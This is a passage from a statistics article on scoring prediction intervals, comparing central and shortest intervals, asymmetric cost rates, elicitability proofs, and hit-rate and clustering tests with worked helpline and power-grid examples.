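Setting both rates to 2/α gives the central interval. Any other pair that satisfies the equation gives a different interval with the same coverage. For the helpline, with rates of 13.3 below and 40 above, the best 90% interval is 0.8 to 36.9 minutes, which leaves out 7.5% of callers at the bottom and 2.5% at the top. Swapping the rates changes the best interval to 0.3 to 25.9 minutes.

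In electricity supply, the rates have a literal meaning. Demand never matches the schedule exactly, so grid operators pay for reserves that can add or remove power at short notice. *Source-Agnostic Sizing of Flexibility Reserves* (2026) sizes these reserves from a prediction interval for the error in the schedule. The two ends of the interval give the downward and upward reserves.

Suppose the error is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 100 megawatts. Holding a megawatt of reserve for an hour costs $10 in either direction. Each megawatt of demand beyond the upward reserve costs $500, and each megawatt of surplus beyond the downward reserve costs $125. Dividing by the $10 price of reserve gives λ_u = 50 and λ_l = 12.5. The best interval leaves a 1/λ_u = 2% chance of a shortfall and a 1/λ_l = 8% chance of an unabsorbed surplus, so it runs from −141 to +205 megawatts.

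The expected cost is then $4,279 an hour. The central 90% interval, from −164 to +164 megawatts, is 17 megawatts narrower but costs $4,596, or 7% more. It is also the shortest 90% interval here, and it is a poor choice only because the costs are unequal. The standard interval score would still rank it higher. That score matches the costs of an operator who pays $200 per megawatt for a miss in either direction, and it can rank forecasts wrongly for anyone with different costs.

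Users often care about only one end of an interval. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) considers a user who buys protection at a cost C per unit and loses L for each unit that the protection fails to cover. The total expense divided by L equals the pinball loss at level 1 − C/L plus a term that the user's decision can't change. The best amount of protection is therefore the 1 − C/L quantile. Shopkeepers face the same problem when they decide how much stock to order, with C as the cost of an unsold unit and L as that cost plus the profit lost on a missed sale.

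In an example from *Application-Driven Learning* (2021), a plant generates power for $10 per megawatt-hour and pays $100 for each megawatt-hour it fails to deliver. Half the time demand is 2 megawatt-hours, and half the time it is less than the plant has scheduled. Scheduling 1 megawatt-hour costs $60 on average, and scheduling 1.1 costs $56. Each additional megawatt-hour costs $10 and saves $100 half the time, so the average cost keeps falling until the plant schedules 2 megawatt-hours, which costs $20. The best amount to schedule is the 90% quantile of demand, because 1 − 10/100 = 0.9.

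Yao and colleagues applied the rule to their cluster to choose a reserve to cover the largest rise above schedule during the next day. Reserve cost a tenth as much as a shortfall, so the target was again the 90% quantile. Their simplest simulation drew each hour's load independently, which exaggerated the swings and led to a reserve of 9.43 kilowatts. Shortfalls occurred in 3.3% of cases, far below the 10% at which adding reserve stops saving money. A simulation that kept the usual hour-to-hour pattern of errors needed 7.59 kilowatts, had shortfalls in 7.6% of cases, and cost 10.6% less.

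These rules work only if the user knows the costs and those costs rise in proportion to the size of the miss. Zhang, Wen and Wu (2022), in *A Contextual Bandit Approach for Value-oriented Prediction Interval Forecasting*, do not assume that the cost rates are known. They use a learning algorithm to select the interval's two quantiles, with the operating costs of a simulated power plant as feedback. They report lower costs than with standard intervals, especially when the plant relies heavily on wind.

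Proportional penalties are harder to justify when large misses do disproportionate damage. A linear score gives ten shortfalls of 10 megawatts the same total penalty as one of 100 megawatts, but the large one may cause a blackout. *Source-Agnostic Sizing of Flexibility Reserves* notes that intervals themselves give the frequency of large errors but not their size, so it also considers reserves based on how large the errors beyond the limit are.

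A lopsided loss is also a poor way to train a whole forecast. *Reliable Grid Forecasting* (2026) reports that a model trained on one high quantile alone can reduce its under-predictions just by shifting its forecasts upward. It proposes training on several quantiles together, with an optional limit on how often the model over-predicts.

### Why this score and not another

Many other scores are proper for central intervals. Take any increasing function g, such as the logarithm for positive quantities, and replace y, l and u with g(y), g(l) and g(u) in the pinball losses. Quantiles carry over to the new scale, so the true quantile is still the best report. The two ends can even have different functions and different weights. Brehmer and Gneiting note that, under technical conditions, every strictly proper score for central intervals is equivalent to one of this form. (A score is strictly proper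 if only the true interval achieves the best expected value.)

They then prove that if the score must also be translation invariant and symmetric, only the interval score remains, up to a constant factor and a term that doesn't depend on the forecast. Translation invariance means that adding the same amount to the interval and the outcome doesn't change the score. For example, if the helpline starts its clock a minute earlier, every wait and every forecast gets a minute longer, and the score should stay the same. Symmetry means that the score doesn't change when all values change sign, as when an accountant records losses instead of profits.

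The proof starts with an outcome exactly on the upper end, where the upper end's loss is zero and the lower end's loss is proportional to g(y) − g(l). By translation invariance, this difference can depend only on the distance y − l, so the increasing function g must be a straight line. The same argument with the outcome on the lower end shows that the function at the upper end is also a straight line. This leaves two ordinary pinball losses, possibly with different weights, and symmetry makes the weights equal.

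Brehmer and Gneiting show that this result still holds if translation invariance is replaced by a condition on units, provided the score is also smooth. The condition is that if every value is multiplied by some factor, the score must be multiplied by the same factor.

For non-central intervals, the conditions still require the functions to be straight lines, but no useful score can be symmetric. This agrees with the unequal rates λ_l and λ_u, since penalizing one side more than the other moves the interval away from the centre.

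If symmetry is the only requirement, many scores qualify. Brehmer and Gneiting describe all of them as mixtures of simple scores, each of which penalizes an end of the interval only when a particular threshold separates it from the outcome. On the helpline, a threshold of 25 minutes would suit a manager who calls in extra staff whenever the forecast upper end exceeds 25, whether it is 26 or 40. The interval score gives every threshold the same weight, which suits users who haven't settled on one.

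The case for the interval score is stronger when an error of a given size matters equally everywhere on the scale. This is roughly true for temperatures, but in Wang's wildfire data an error of ten acres is enormous for a typical fire and negligible for the largest ones. The interval score computed on logarithms is also proper for central intervals and may suit such data better, but it is not translation invariant.

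### Outliers, units and infinite averages

Penalties grow with distance from the interval, so a few extreme outcomes can dominate an average. Only one caller in 400 waits longer than an hour, but a one-hour wait adds a 601-point penalty to the score of the helpline's central interval. Over 100 callers, that one call raises the average by 6 points, as much as making every interval 6 minutes wider.

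An extreme outcome has less effect on a comparison between forecasters because it raises both scores. The scores of the central and shortest intervals differ by 132 points whether the caller waits 35 minutes, an hour or ten hours, since the gap depends only on how far apart the intervals are. A ranking that rests on a few long waits is still fragile, because a 132-point difference on one call outweighs twenty ordinary calls at 6.4 points each.

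The interval score is also in the units of the outcome, which causes trouble when cases differ in scale. *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (Bolin and Wallin, 2019) examines this problem for the continuous ranked probability score, which scores whole distributions by combining pinball losses at all levels. In its example, two quantities have bell-curve distributions, one ten times as spread out as the other, and the average score depends mostly on how well a model predicts the more variable one. A model can therefore get the better average score despite a much worse forecast of the steadier quantity. The interval score has the same problem. If a forecaster's intervals are 20% too narrow for both quantities, the error adds ten times as many points to the score for the more variable one.

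Bolin and Wallin don't always consider this dependence on scale a flaw. When the outcomes are numbers of disease cases in counties of different sizes, a score that removed the effect of scale would give each person in a small county more weight than each person in a large one. But for unrelated quantities, the sum of the scores has no clear meaning. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), which evaluates AI forecasting systems, therefore compares them question by question and never averages raw scores across questions. *QuantSightBench* (2026), a test of language models' numerical forecasts, scores logarithms so that the questions with the largest numbers don't dominate.

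The interval score also requires an outcome with a finite mean, as both Brehmer and Gneiting and the documentation of the R function *interval_sf* state. For example, a very heavy-tailed loss that exceeds x with probability 1/x has no finite mean. Its central 90% interval runs from 1.05 to 20, but the expected score is infinite for that interval and every other finite one. The average score in a sample tends to keep growing as more losses arrive.

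Two fixed intervals can still be compared on the same losses, because the difference between their scores is bounded. It never exceeds about 190 points for the central interval and the shortest interval, which runs from 1 to 10. The average difference therefore converges, even though neither interval's average score does. But comparing one forecaster's average score with a figure from another set of losses would be meaningless. Scoring the logarithms avoids the problem here, since the logarithm of this loss has a mean of 1.

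Infinite intervals cause a similar difficulty, because their width alone makes the score infinite. *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) compares methods that sometimes produce such intervals. It averages the score over the finite intervals and reports the share of infinite ones separately. Readers need both numbers, because if a method gives infinite intervals for all the hard cases, its average score covers only the easy ones.

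## Why the interval score prefers the central interval, and whether any score rewards the shortest

The helpline's central and shortest 90% intervals are both correct. The shortest is 6.4 minutes narrower, but the central one has the better expected interval score. The same is true of the repair bill. Each expected score in the table is the interval's width plus its average penalty for misses.

| Forecast | 90% interval | Width | Average penalty | Expected score |
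|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline wait, in minutes | central, 0.5 to 30.0 | 29.4 | 10.3 | 39.7 |
| Helpline wait, in minutes | shortest, 0 to 23.0 | 23.0 | 20.0 | 43.0 |
| Repair bill, in thousands of dollars | central, 0.19 to 5.18 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 8.4 |
| Repair bill, in thousands of dollars | shortest, 0.04 to 3.61 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 9.2 |

Helpline waits follow an exponential distribution, so callers who wait longer than an interval's upper end exceed it by ten minutes on average, wherever that end is. The shortest interval misses 10% of callers this way, and at 20 points per minute the penalty averages 20 points per call. The central interval misses only 5% of callers at the top, for an average penalty of 10 points, and the very short waits below its lower end add another 0.3. A forecaster who knows the distribution exactly and reports the shortest interval therefore scores 8% worse on the helpline,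 and 9% worse on the repair bill, than with the central interval, despite the shortest interval's smaller width.

### Two quantiles, not a short range

*Comment on Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Cooke, 2022) gives an example in which width plays no part. The outcome is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The intervals from 0.05 to 0.95 and from 0.1 to 1 are equally wide and both cover 90%, so both are shortest intervals. The central interval has the better expected interval score, 0.95 against 1.00, because outcomes that fall outside it miss by 0.025 on average, compared with 0.05 for the other interval.

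Askanazi and colleagues show that a wider interval with too little coverage can get a better interval score than the correct shortest one. In their example, the quantity lies between 0 and 1 and exceeds x with probability (1 − x)^10, so its density is highest at zero and falls steadily. The shortest 75% interval runs from 0 to 0.13. They compare it with an interval from 0.02 to 0.21, made by moving both ends of the central 75% interval up a little. This shifted interval is wider and covers only 70% of outcomes, but its expected score is 0.26, which is better than the shortest interval's 0.29. The true central interval also scores about 0.26, and the shifted interval does nearly as well because its ends are close to the same two quantiles.

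The interval score applies a separate pinball loss to each end of an interval, so it scores the ends of the helpline's shortest interval as forecasts of the 5% and 95% quantiles. The lower end is 0 minutes, but the true 5% quantile is 0.5, and the upper end is 23.0, but the true 95% quantile is 30.0. The lower error adds 0.25 points to the expected score and the upper error adds 3.07, which together make up the whole gap between the expected scores of the shortest and central intervals.

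Penalising misses at different rates on the two sides could make the shortest interval the best report. For the repair bill, the rates would have to be about 2,000 for misses below the interval and 10 for misses above it. If the standard deviation of the bill's logarithm were 0.5 instead of 1, they would have to be about 100 and 11. The organiser of a competition would therefore need to know the distribution to set the rates, but the forecasters are supposed to supply that distribution. Askanazi and colleagues point out that this problem disappears if every forecast distribution is a bell curve, because equal rates then make the shortest interval the best report, whatever the centre and spread.

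### Cooke's other objections

Cooke also objects that the interval score, where lower is better, rewards forecasters for claiming lower coverage. In his example, the central 90% interval scores 0.95, the central 80% interval 0.90 and the central 2% interval 0.51, so an expert who could choose the level would choose the lowest one. Cooke adds that an expert who reports the single point 0.5 and calls it a 40% interval scores 0.83, which is better than the honest 90% interval's 0.95.

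These comparisons mix levels, and the score is only proper for forecasts at the same level. The expert's true 40% interval, from 0.3 to 0.7, scores 0.70 and beats the point when both are scored at 40%. If the expert calls the point a 90% interval, it scores 5. The objection therefore applies to anyone who compares average scores across levels, but not to an organiser who fixes the level in advance.

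*Rewarding Honesty vs Rewarding Accuracy* (Cooke, 2022) argues more broadly that proper scores encourage experts to be honest about one quantity at a time, which is different from being accurate over many. Suppose an expert gives each of 100 coin tosses a 50% chance of heads. Heads and tails then earn the same score, so the expert's total is the same after 100 heads as after 50 heads and 50 tails. The total alone does not show that something is wrong, but a comparison with a rival who had said 90% for each toss would, because the rival would score much better on 100 heads.

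Cooke gives a similar example for the continuous ranked probability score, which scores whole distributions. The outcome is again equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. One expert forecasts an even spread from 0 to 0.7, and another from 0.3 to 0.7. The first forecast rules out 30% of the actual outcomes and the second 60%, but both have an expected score of 0.197 because the second is sharper and its errors are smaller. Cooke takes this as a reason to judge experts on relative frequencies over many questions. Any single score that rewards both sharpness and accuracy will let a gain in one offset some loss in the other, so the example is more an objection to how this score weighs the two than to a mistake in it.

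### A fixed charge for every miss

Since charging by distance leads to quantiles, an obvious alternative is to charge the same amount for every miss. The score is then the width plus a fixed charge λ whenever the outcome falls outside the interval, and its expected value is

(u − l) + λ × (probability of a miss).

Raising the upper end slightly adds to the width and lowers the expected penalty by λ times the probability added. These effects balance where the density is 1/λ, and the same holds at the lower end. The best interval therefore has equal densities at its ends, which is the condition for a shortest interval. Askanazi and colleagues prove that the best interval has equal densities at its ends under any smooth loss that depends only on the width and on whether the outcome was inside.

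The forecaster's best report is therefore the shortest interval for some level of coverage, but that level depends on the distribution. On the helpline, with a charge of λ = 100, the best interval ends where the density is 0.01, so it runs from 0 to 23.0 minutes and covers 90%. If the mean wait rises to 20 minutes, the best interval is 0 to 32.2 minutes and covers only 80%. If the mean falls to 5 minutes, the best interval is 0 to 15.0 minutes and covers 95%. For a mean of m minutes the coverage is 1 − m/100, so to keep getting 90% intervals, the organiser must change the charge whenever the mean changes.

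The same pattern appears when a forecaster minimizes average width and requires 90% coverage only on average. The resulting intervals tend to cover too much when the spread is small and too little when it is large (*Boosted Conformal Prediction Intervals*, 2024). Suppose the mean wait is 5 minutes on half of all days and 20 minutes on the other half. The narrowest intervals with 90% average coverage cover 96% of waits on quiet days and 84% on busy ones. They are 8% narrower on average than intervals that cover 90% every day, but a wait is four times as likely to fall outside its interval on a busy day as on a quiet one.

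### Casella's paradox and its repairs

A fixed penalty for each miss also leads to Casella's paradox, in which a worthless point forecast can beat the 95% interval. Suppose the outcome is normally distributed with standard deviation σ and a miss adds 10 to the score, where lower scores are better. A point forecast practically always misses, so it scores 10 whatever σ is. The 95% interval has a width of 3.92σ and misses 5% of the time, so its average score is 3.92σ + 0.5. The point forecast therefore wins when σ is greater than about 2.4.

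| σ | Score of the 95% interval | Score of a point | Width of the best interval | Coverage of the best interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 10 | 3.3 | 90% |
| 2 | 8.3 | 10 | 4.7 | 76% |
| 3 | 12.3 | 10 | 4.5 | 55% |
| 4 | 16.2 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

The point forecast beats the 95% interval once σ exceeds 2.42, and it beats every interval once σ exceeds 3.99. Before σ reaches 3.99, the best interval has already started to narrow as σ grows, so the score rewards less certain forecasters for claiming more precision.

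The paradox arose in work on confidence intervals. Casella, Hwang and Robert (1993), in *A Paradox in Decision-Theoretic Interval Estimation*, studied losses that combine an interval's size and coverage in a straight line and showed that the intervals they lead to can behave in this way. One of their remedies replaces the width by a quantity that levels off:

width / (width + k), minus 1 if the interval contains the outcome.

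The first term never reaches 1, however wide the interval is. A point scores 0, and on the helpline some interval always scores below 0, so a point is never the best choice. The table shows the coverage of the best interval for different mean waits. Each score's constant is set to give 90% coverage when the mean wait is ten minutes.

| Mean wait, in minutes | Fixed charge of 100 per miss | Width / (width + 41) |
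|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 93% |
| 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 20 | 80% | 88% |
| 50 | 50% | 94% |
| 100 | 0% | 98% |

The repair removes the paradox and keeps coverage within ten points while the mean grows twentyfold. But no value of k would produce 90% intervals, because coverage depends on the ratio of the mean to k. Askanazi and colleagues call parametric forms that consistently describe a desired trade-off "elusive".

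Schlag and van der Weele proposed a different remedy in 2015, for outcomes that must lie within a known range. Their rule gives 0 for a miss and (1 − s)^λ for a hit, where s is the share of the range that the interval takes up. A single point scores 0 because it never hits, and the full range scores 0 because s = 1, so the best interval lies between them. If every value in the range is equally likely, the best interval covers 1/(1 + λ) of the outcomes, so λ = 1/9 gives 90% coverage. With the same λ, the best interval for Askanazi and colleagues' skewed quantity covers 98.9%. Lowering that to 90% requires λ = 10/9, which would reduce coverage in the equally likely case to 47%.

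Under this score, if the density has a single peak, the best interval has coverage of at least 1/(1 + λ), because the density outside the interval is never higher than at its ends. If an organiser sets λ = 1/9, forecasters who report their best interval will report one with at least 90% coverage, and often much more.

Kabaila (2012), in *Note on a paradox in decision-theoretic interval estimation*, divides the width by the standard deviation. For the mean of a normal distribution, this recovers the usual confidence interval. Kabaila still advises against using the method for other problems, because width and coverage are very different criteria and should not be combined linearly. He recommends minimizing the average width among intervals whose coverage never falls below the target.

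Askanazi and colleagues justify a similar rule with a game in which a forecaster is penalised for width and an opponent sets the penalty for falling short of the target coverage. If that penalty has no limit, the forecaster's only safe choice is the shortest interval with correct coverage. If it has a limit, the limit must be high enough that giving up coverage never lowers the total penalty. On the helpline, the last percentage point of coverage adds about one minute of width, so the limit must exceed one minute per point. When the mean wait is 20 minutes, it must exceed two minutes per point.

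A very high penalty for falling short of the target coverage does no harm in this game, because coverage above the target earns no reward. But the penalty depends on the coverage rate over a whole record of forecasts, so it can't be used to score a single forecast. It also lets forecasters cover less on busy days and more on quiet ones.

### Why no score works for every distribution

A feature of a distribution is elicitable if some score makes its true value the uniquely best report. The central interval is elicitable because the interval score does this whenever the two quantiles are unique. An example in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) proves that no score does this for the shortest interval if forecasters may hold a wide enough range of beliefs. In that case, a better formula could not fix the failures described above.

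Suppose courier A delivers 90% of its parcels within one hour, with every moment in that hour equally likely, and the other 10% between two and five hours. Courier B delivers 90% within two hours and the other 10% between two and five hours. The shortest 90% interval is 0 to 1 hour for A and 0 to 2 hours for B.

Now suppose the forecaster does not know who has the parcel and gives courier B a probability w. The range from 0 to 1 hour then contains 90% − 45% × w of the probability, which is below 90% for any w above zero. The missing probability lies between one and two hours, and the forecaster needs all of it to get back to 90%. So the shortest 90% interval is 0 to 1 hour when w is exactly zero, and it jumps to 0 to 2 hours for any w above zero.

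Suppose that some score always made the shortest interval the uniquely best report. Let D be the expected score of "0 to 1" minus the expected score of "0 to 2", with lower scores better. When courier A certainly has the parcel, D must be negative. Say it is −1. When courier B certainly has it, D must be positive, say 8. If the forecaster is unsure, the expected score is the average of the two cases, weighted by their probabilities:

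D = −1 × (1 − w) + 8 × w = 9w − 1.

D is negative until w reaches 1/9. At w = 5%, "0 to 1" still gets the better expected score, although it covers only 87.75% of deliveries. Other values for the two certain cases would move the crossing point, but not to zero, because D is linear in w and a score for the shortest interval would need D to be negative at w = 0 and positive immediately afterwards. The values −1 and 8 come from a real score, the width plus a fixed penalty of 20 per miss.

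Statisticians often use a simpler test to rule out scores. If the same report is correct for two distributions, it must also be correct for any mixture of them. The variance fails because an outcome that is certainly 0 and one that is certainly 1 both have a variance of zero, while an even mixture has a variance of 0.25. Brehmer and Gneiting show that the shortest interval passes the test when outcomes are continuous, so the impossibility appears only when the correct report jumps, as it does with the couriers.

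No score can reward forecasters simply for giving an interval with exactly 90% coverage, whatever its length, unless the organiser also says which one. Suppose a score did. Take two distributions under which 0 to 10 covers 90%, and a second interval that covers 95% under one and 85% under the other. The second interval has the wrong coverage under each distribution, so its expected score must be worse than that of 0 to 10. Under an even mixture of the two distributions, both intervals cover exactly 90%, so their expected scores should be equal. But each interval's expected score under the mixture is the average of its expected scores under the two distributions, so the second interval's is still worse.

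### Where the impossibility applies

The couriers' distributions have stepped densities, which few real forecasts do. Later results rest on more realistic assumptions. Brehmer and Gneiting prove that, for whole-number outcomes such as sales or disease cases, no score rewards the shortest interval if the possible forecasts include every single-peaked distribution with its peak at some given value of 1 or more.

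For continuous outcomes, their theorem needs a distribution whose shortest interval borders a gap where no outcome can fall, together with all shifted, stretched and mixed versions of it. For any coverage above 50%, one can build such a distribution from any distribution with a limited range. *Forecast Evaluation of Quantiles, Prediction Intervals, and other Set-Valued Functionals* (Fissler, Frongillo and colleagues, 2020) proves that even scores that can be infinite fail to reward the shortest interval if the forecasts may include every distribution with a bounded density.

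Neither proof covers mixtures of bell curves, an important open case because forecasters use them widely. Their densities are positive everywhere, so there are no gaps, and extending the interval slightly can make up for a small loss of coverage. Fissler and colleagues conjecture that, for a related class of distributions without gaps, no score rewards the shortest interval.

Even a positive answer would have limited use. Mixtures of bell curves can come arbitrarily close to the couriers' distributions. If the score were bounded, its expected values for these mixtures would have to approach its expected values for the couriers, and "0 to 1" and "0 to 2" would have to tie when courier A certainly has the parcel. For mixtures that closely resemble courier A, the correct interval would then have almost the same expected score as one twice as wide.

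A score that rewards the shortest interval does exist when the forecasts are restricted enough. If every density falls steadily from zero, as on the helpline, the shortest 90% interval runs from zero to the 90% quantile. The organiser can therefore score the upper end with pinball loss at level 0.9. Mixtures of such densities also fall steadily, so the couriers' gap cannot arise.

The 100% interval, which runs from the smallest possible value to the largest, is another special case. Fissler and colleagues give a score for it, but that score gives an infinite penalty to any outcome outside the interval, and no score that takes only finite values exists for this interval.

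### Intervals that do have a score

An organiser can score a modal interval, the most probable interval of a given width, by counting how often the outcome falls inside it. Brehmer and Gneiting prove that this is essentially the only suitable score when the possible forecasts include all densities that are zero outside some finite range. The central interval, by contrast, has many suitable scores.

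The helpline's shortest 90% interval is also its modal interval of 23 minutes, which suggests scoring the shortest interval by fixing its width, though the organiser would have to know the right width in advance. If the mean wait rises to 20 minutes, the best 23-minute window covers only 68% of callers. Brehmer and Gneiting leave open whether the connection between modal and shortest intervals could be used to score the shortest interval for some narrow class of distributions.

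An interval can also have fixed coverage and a proper score without being central. A loss that Pouplin and colleagues published in 2024 multiplies the outcome's distances from the two ends. For an interval from a to b with target coverage c, the loss is

(1 − c)(y − a)(b − y) if y is inside, and c(y − a)(y − b) if y is outside.

De Leon and colleagues show that the best interval under this loss has coverage c and that the average outcome inside it equals the average of all outcomes. For the helpline at 90%, this interval runs from 0.8 to 39.3 minutes, because it must include enough long waits to bring its average up to ten minutes. It is nine minutes wider than the central interval. The loss also grows with the square of an extreme outcome, so it requires a finite variance and is more sensitive to outliers than the interval score.

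De Leon and colleagues add a term that shifts the average inside the interval by a chosen amount and leaves the coverage unchanged. The correct shift gives the shortest interval. For the repair bill at 90% coverage, this shift is −$528, but it would be −$130 if the standard deviation of the bill's logarithm were 0.5. The organiser has to know the distribution to choose the shift, as with the unequal rates of the interval score.

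Under another loss, which Askanazi and colleagues credit to Rice, Lumley and Szpiro, the best interval is the mean plus or minus a fixed number of standard deviations. Its coverage again varies with the distribution. With 1.645 standard deviations on either side, it covers 90% of a normal distribution. For the helpline, it runs from −6.4 to 26.4 minutes, which includes impossible negative waits, and covers 93%.

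*A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) summarizes results showing that other natural kinds of interval, defined by their midpoint or by one end, have no suitable score in general, unless that end is a quantile. Fissler and colleagues prove this for intervals centred on the mean when the score is smooth.

Fissler and colleagues also devised a way to score a report of all the 90% intervals at once. For each possible lower end, the forecaster reports the lowest upper end that brings coverage to 90%. The score is based on a large set of candidate intervals. If the forecaster's list includes a candidate and the outcome falls outside it, the penalty is 0.9. If the list leaves out a candidate and the outcome falls inside it, the penalty is 0.1. When a candidate has probability p of containing the outcome, the expected penalty is 0.9(1 − p) for including it and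 0.1p for leaving it out. Including it gives the smaller expected penalty exactly when p exceeds 90%, so the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting honestly.

Anyone can then pick the shortest interval from the list. This does not contradict the impossibility result, because the forecaster is scored on the whole list and never chooses which interval to submit. Fissler and colleagues prove that the list does not always determine the full distribution.

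### What to ask forecasters for

Brehmer and Gneiting conclude that organisers should ask for central intervals and use the interval score. Forecasters then know which two quantiles to report, and nobody can gain by reporting something else. Later work has taken the same approach. For example, *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) scores the range between the 25% and 75% quantiles with the interval score. Askanazi and colleagues suspect that quantile-based intervals dominate because proper scores exist for them, and that forecasters accept some extra width in exchange. Users with skewed outcomes get a wider range as a result.

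Askanazi and colleagues prefer to abandon interval forecasts and ask for full distributions. Simulation has made these easy to produce, and proper scores for them already exist, such as the logarithm of the density the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Brehmer and Gneiting also call full distributions the gold standard, so the two groups disagree mainly about what to do with intervals. But many users cannot read a full distribution, and many forecasters, particularly those who forecast by judgment, find it easier to supply a few quantiles.

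A third possibility is for the organiser to score the whole distribution and use the shortest interval only as a summary of it. A helpline forecaster would submit the exponential distribution, and callers would see "0 to 23 minutes". The forecaster gains nothing by distorting the distribution to make the range look better. However, the score rewards accuracy everywhere, including in parts of the distribution that don't affect the interval's ends. When all the forecasts are imperfect, the one with the best score may not have the best shortest interval.

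Going the other way, from a reported interval to a distribution, works less well. Askanazi and colleagues describe a method that assumes each reported range is a shortest 90% interval, finds the distribution closest to the true one that has this shortest interval, and scores that distribution. An honest forecaster gets the best expected score, but so does anyone else whose distribution has the same shortest interval. The method also requires the true distribution, which the organiser does not have. Askanazi and colleagues suggest estimating it with a flexible statistical model, but then the ranking of the forecasters depends partly on how good that model is.

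## Checking coverage and width separately, and how that can mislead

Researchers who publish new forecasting methods often judge intervals by their empirical coverage and average width instead of a single score. Machine-learning papers call these PICP (prediction interval coverage probability) and MPIW (mean prediction interval width). *Convolution Smoothed Quantile Regression for XGBoost* (2026) reports coverage, width and an interval score, on the grounds that the field has no single gold standard.

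To compare datasets with different units, many authors divide the average width by the range of the outcomes, which depends only on the smallest and largest values. If the longest wait in the helpline's records were two hours instead of one, the normalised width of every method would fall by half without any interval changing. The methods would keep the same order on that dataset, but comparisons with other datasets would change.

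The usual way to compare methods on coverage and width is to discard those with too little coverage and prefer the narrowest of the rest. Park, Song and Lim (2026) mark the winners this way in the main table of *Quantile-Free Uncertainty Quantification in Graph Neural Networks*. On their education dataset, the narrowest intervals that reached the 90% target had an average width of 0.57 and covered 99% of outcomes. A standard quantile method had an average width of 0.32 but covered 88%, so it didn't qualify. The rule excludes a method that falls two points short of the target but doesn't penalize one that exceeds it by nine. It also doesn't account for sampling error in the 88% figure.

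### Testing the hit rate

The standard test for whether a shortfall is more than bad luck comes from Paul Kupiec's *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models* (1995), a Federal Reserve paper. Suppose n forecasts produced x misses. If the misses are independent and each has probability α, this record has probability (1 − α)^(n−x) × α^x. The miss rate that makes the record most probable is the observed one, x/n. The test compares the two probabilities:

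LR = 2 ln { [(1 − x/n)^(n−x) × (x/n)^x] / [(1 − α)^(n−x) × α^x] }.

This likelihood ratio is zero when the observed miss rate equals α and grows as the two move apart. According to *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), the ratio has a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom in large samples when the coverage is correct. A variable with that distribution exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time, so 3.84 is the usual cutoff.

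If 84 of 100 outcomes fall inside a forecaster's 90% intervals, then

LR = 2 × [84 ln(0.84/0.90) + 16 ln(0.16/0.10)] ≈ 3.4.

This is below the cutoff, so the forecaster passes. Any count from 84 to 95 hits passes. A forecaster whose true coverage is 85% will land in that range about two times in three, so a test on 100 forecasts detects the problem only about one time in three. Larger samples detect it much more often. With 870 hits in 1,000, the ratio is 9.2, which is above the cutoff.

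For a borderline record like 84 in 100, the result depends on which test is used. Wallis (2001) recasts the likelihood-ratio tests as Pearson chi-squared tests, which compare observed counts with expected ones, and also considers their exact distributions in small samples. Pearson's statistic for 84 hits is (84 − 90)²/90 + (16 − 10)²/10 = 4.0, which is above the cutoff. The exact calculation agrees with Kupiec's version, because a forecaster with true coverage of 90% is six or more hits away from 90 in 6.4% of samples.

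Someone who worries only about too little coverage would count only the low side. If 90% intervals have their nominal coverage, the probability of 84 or fewer hits in 100 forecasts is 4.0%. *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses a one-sided rule of this kind, accepting a method if its coverage is no more than 1.645 standard errors below the nominal level. For 90% intervals, that means at least 85.1% with 100 forecasts, so 84 hits would fail, and at least 88.4% with 1,000.

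### Testing for runs of misses

Kupiec's test does not depend on the order of the misses. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, objected that most earlier work tested only overall coverage and assumed errors with a constant spread, even where this was clearly false. He studied exchange rates, which go through calm and turbulent periods. Intervals of constant width are too wide in the calm periods and too narrow in the turbulent ones, so the misses cluster.

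His test looks at pairs of successive forecasts. In the notation of *The Uncertain Shape of Grey Swans* (2020), n₀₁ is the number of times a miss followed a hit, n₁₁ the number of times a miss followed a miss, and n₀₀ and n₁₀ count the hits that followed a hit and a miss. Let π₀ be the miss rate after a hit, π₁ the miss rate after a miss, and π the miss rate overall. The statistic

2 ln { [(1 − π₀)^n₀₀ × π₀^n₀₁ × (1 − π₁)^n₁₀ × π₁^n₁₁] / [(1 − π)^(n₀₀+n₁₀) × π^(n₀₁+n₁₁)] }

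is zero if misses are equally common after hits and after misses. Adding Kupiec's ratio gives a joint test of the hit rate and of independence, with a cutoff of 5.99.

Suppose 100 daily 90% intervals miss ten times, in two runs of five days. Kupiec's ratio is zero because the miss rate is exactly 10%. But a miss came after a hit in only 2 of 89 cases, and after another miss in 8 of 10. The joint statistic is 35.7, far above the cutoff.

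The test does not detect milder clustering. If only three of the ten misses come straight after another miss, the miss rate is 30% after a miss and 8% after a hit, but the statistic is only 3.6. The test also compares each day only with the day before. Intervals that miss every tenth day, perhaps because the helpline sends out bills then, produce a statistic of about 2.3 and pass, even though the misses are predictable from the date.

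The test detects clustering least often when misses are rare. *Continuous Hidden Markov Models for Equity Returns* (2026) reports the test's detection rates in simulated records of 572 forecasts. With a 5% miss rate overall, rising to 24% after a miss and falling to 4% after a hit, the test detected the clustering in 83.9% of records. With a 1% miss rate and equally strong clustering, it did so in only 42.6%, because a record then contains only about six misses.

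### Correct on average, wrong in particular cases

Marginal coverage is the coverage over all cases. Conditional coverage is the coverage among cases that share something the forecaster could have known beforehand, such as the day of the week or the state of the economy. A forecaster can have perfect marginal coverage and poor conditional coverage, because coverage that is too high in some groups can offset coverage that is too low in others.

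Take again a helpline with a mean wait of 5 minutes on quiet days and 20 minutes on busy days, with half of all calls on each kind. A forecaster who ignores the difference gives every caller the same range, 0.4 to 46.1 minutes. Over all calls, exactly 5% of waits fall below it and 5% above it, so it meets even the two-sided definition of calibration. The misses are badly distributed, though:

| | Waits below the range | Waits above the range | Coverage |
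|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet days | 8.0% | 0.01% | 92.0% |
| Busy days | 2.0% | 10.0% | 88.0% |
| All days | 5.0% | 5.0% | 90.0% |

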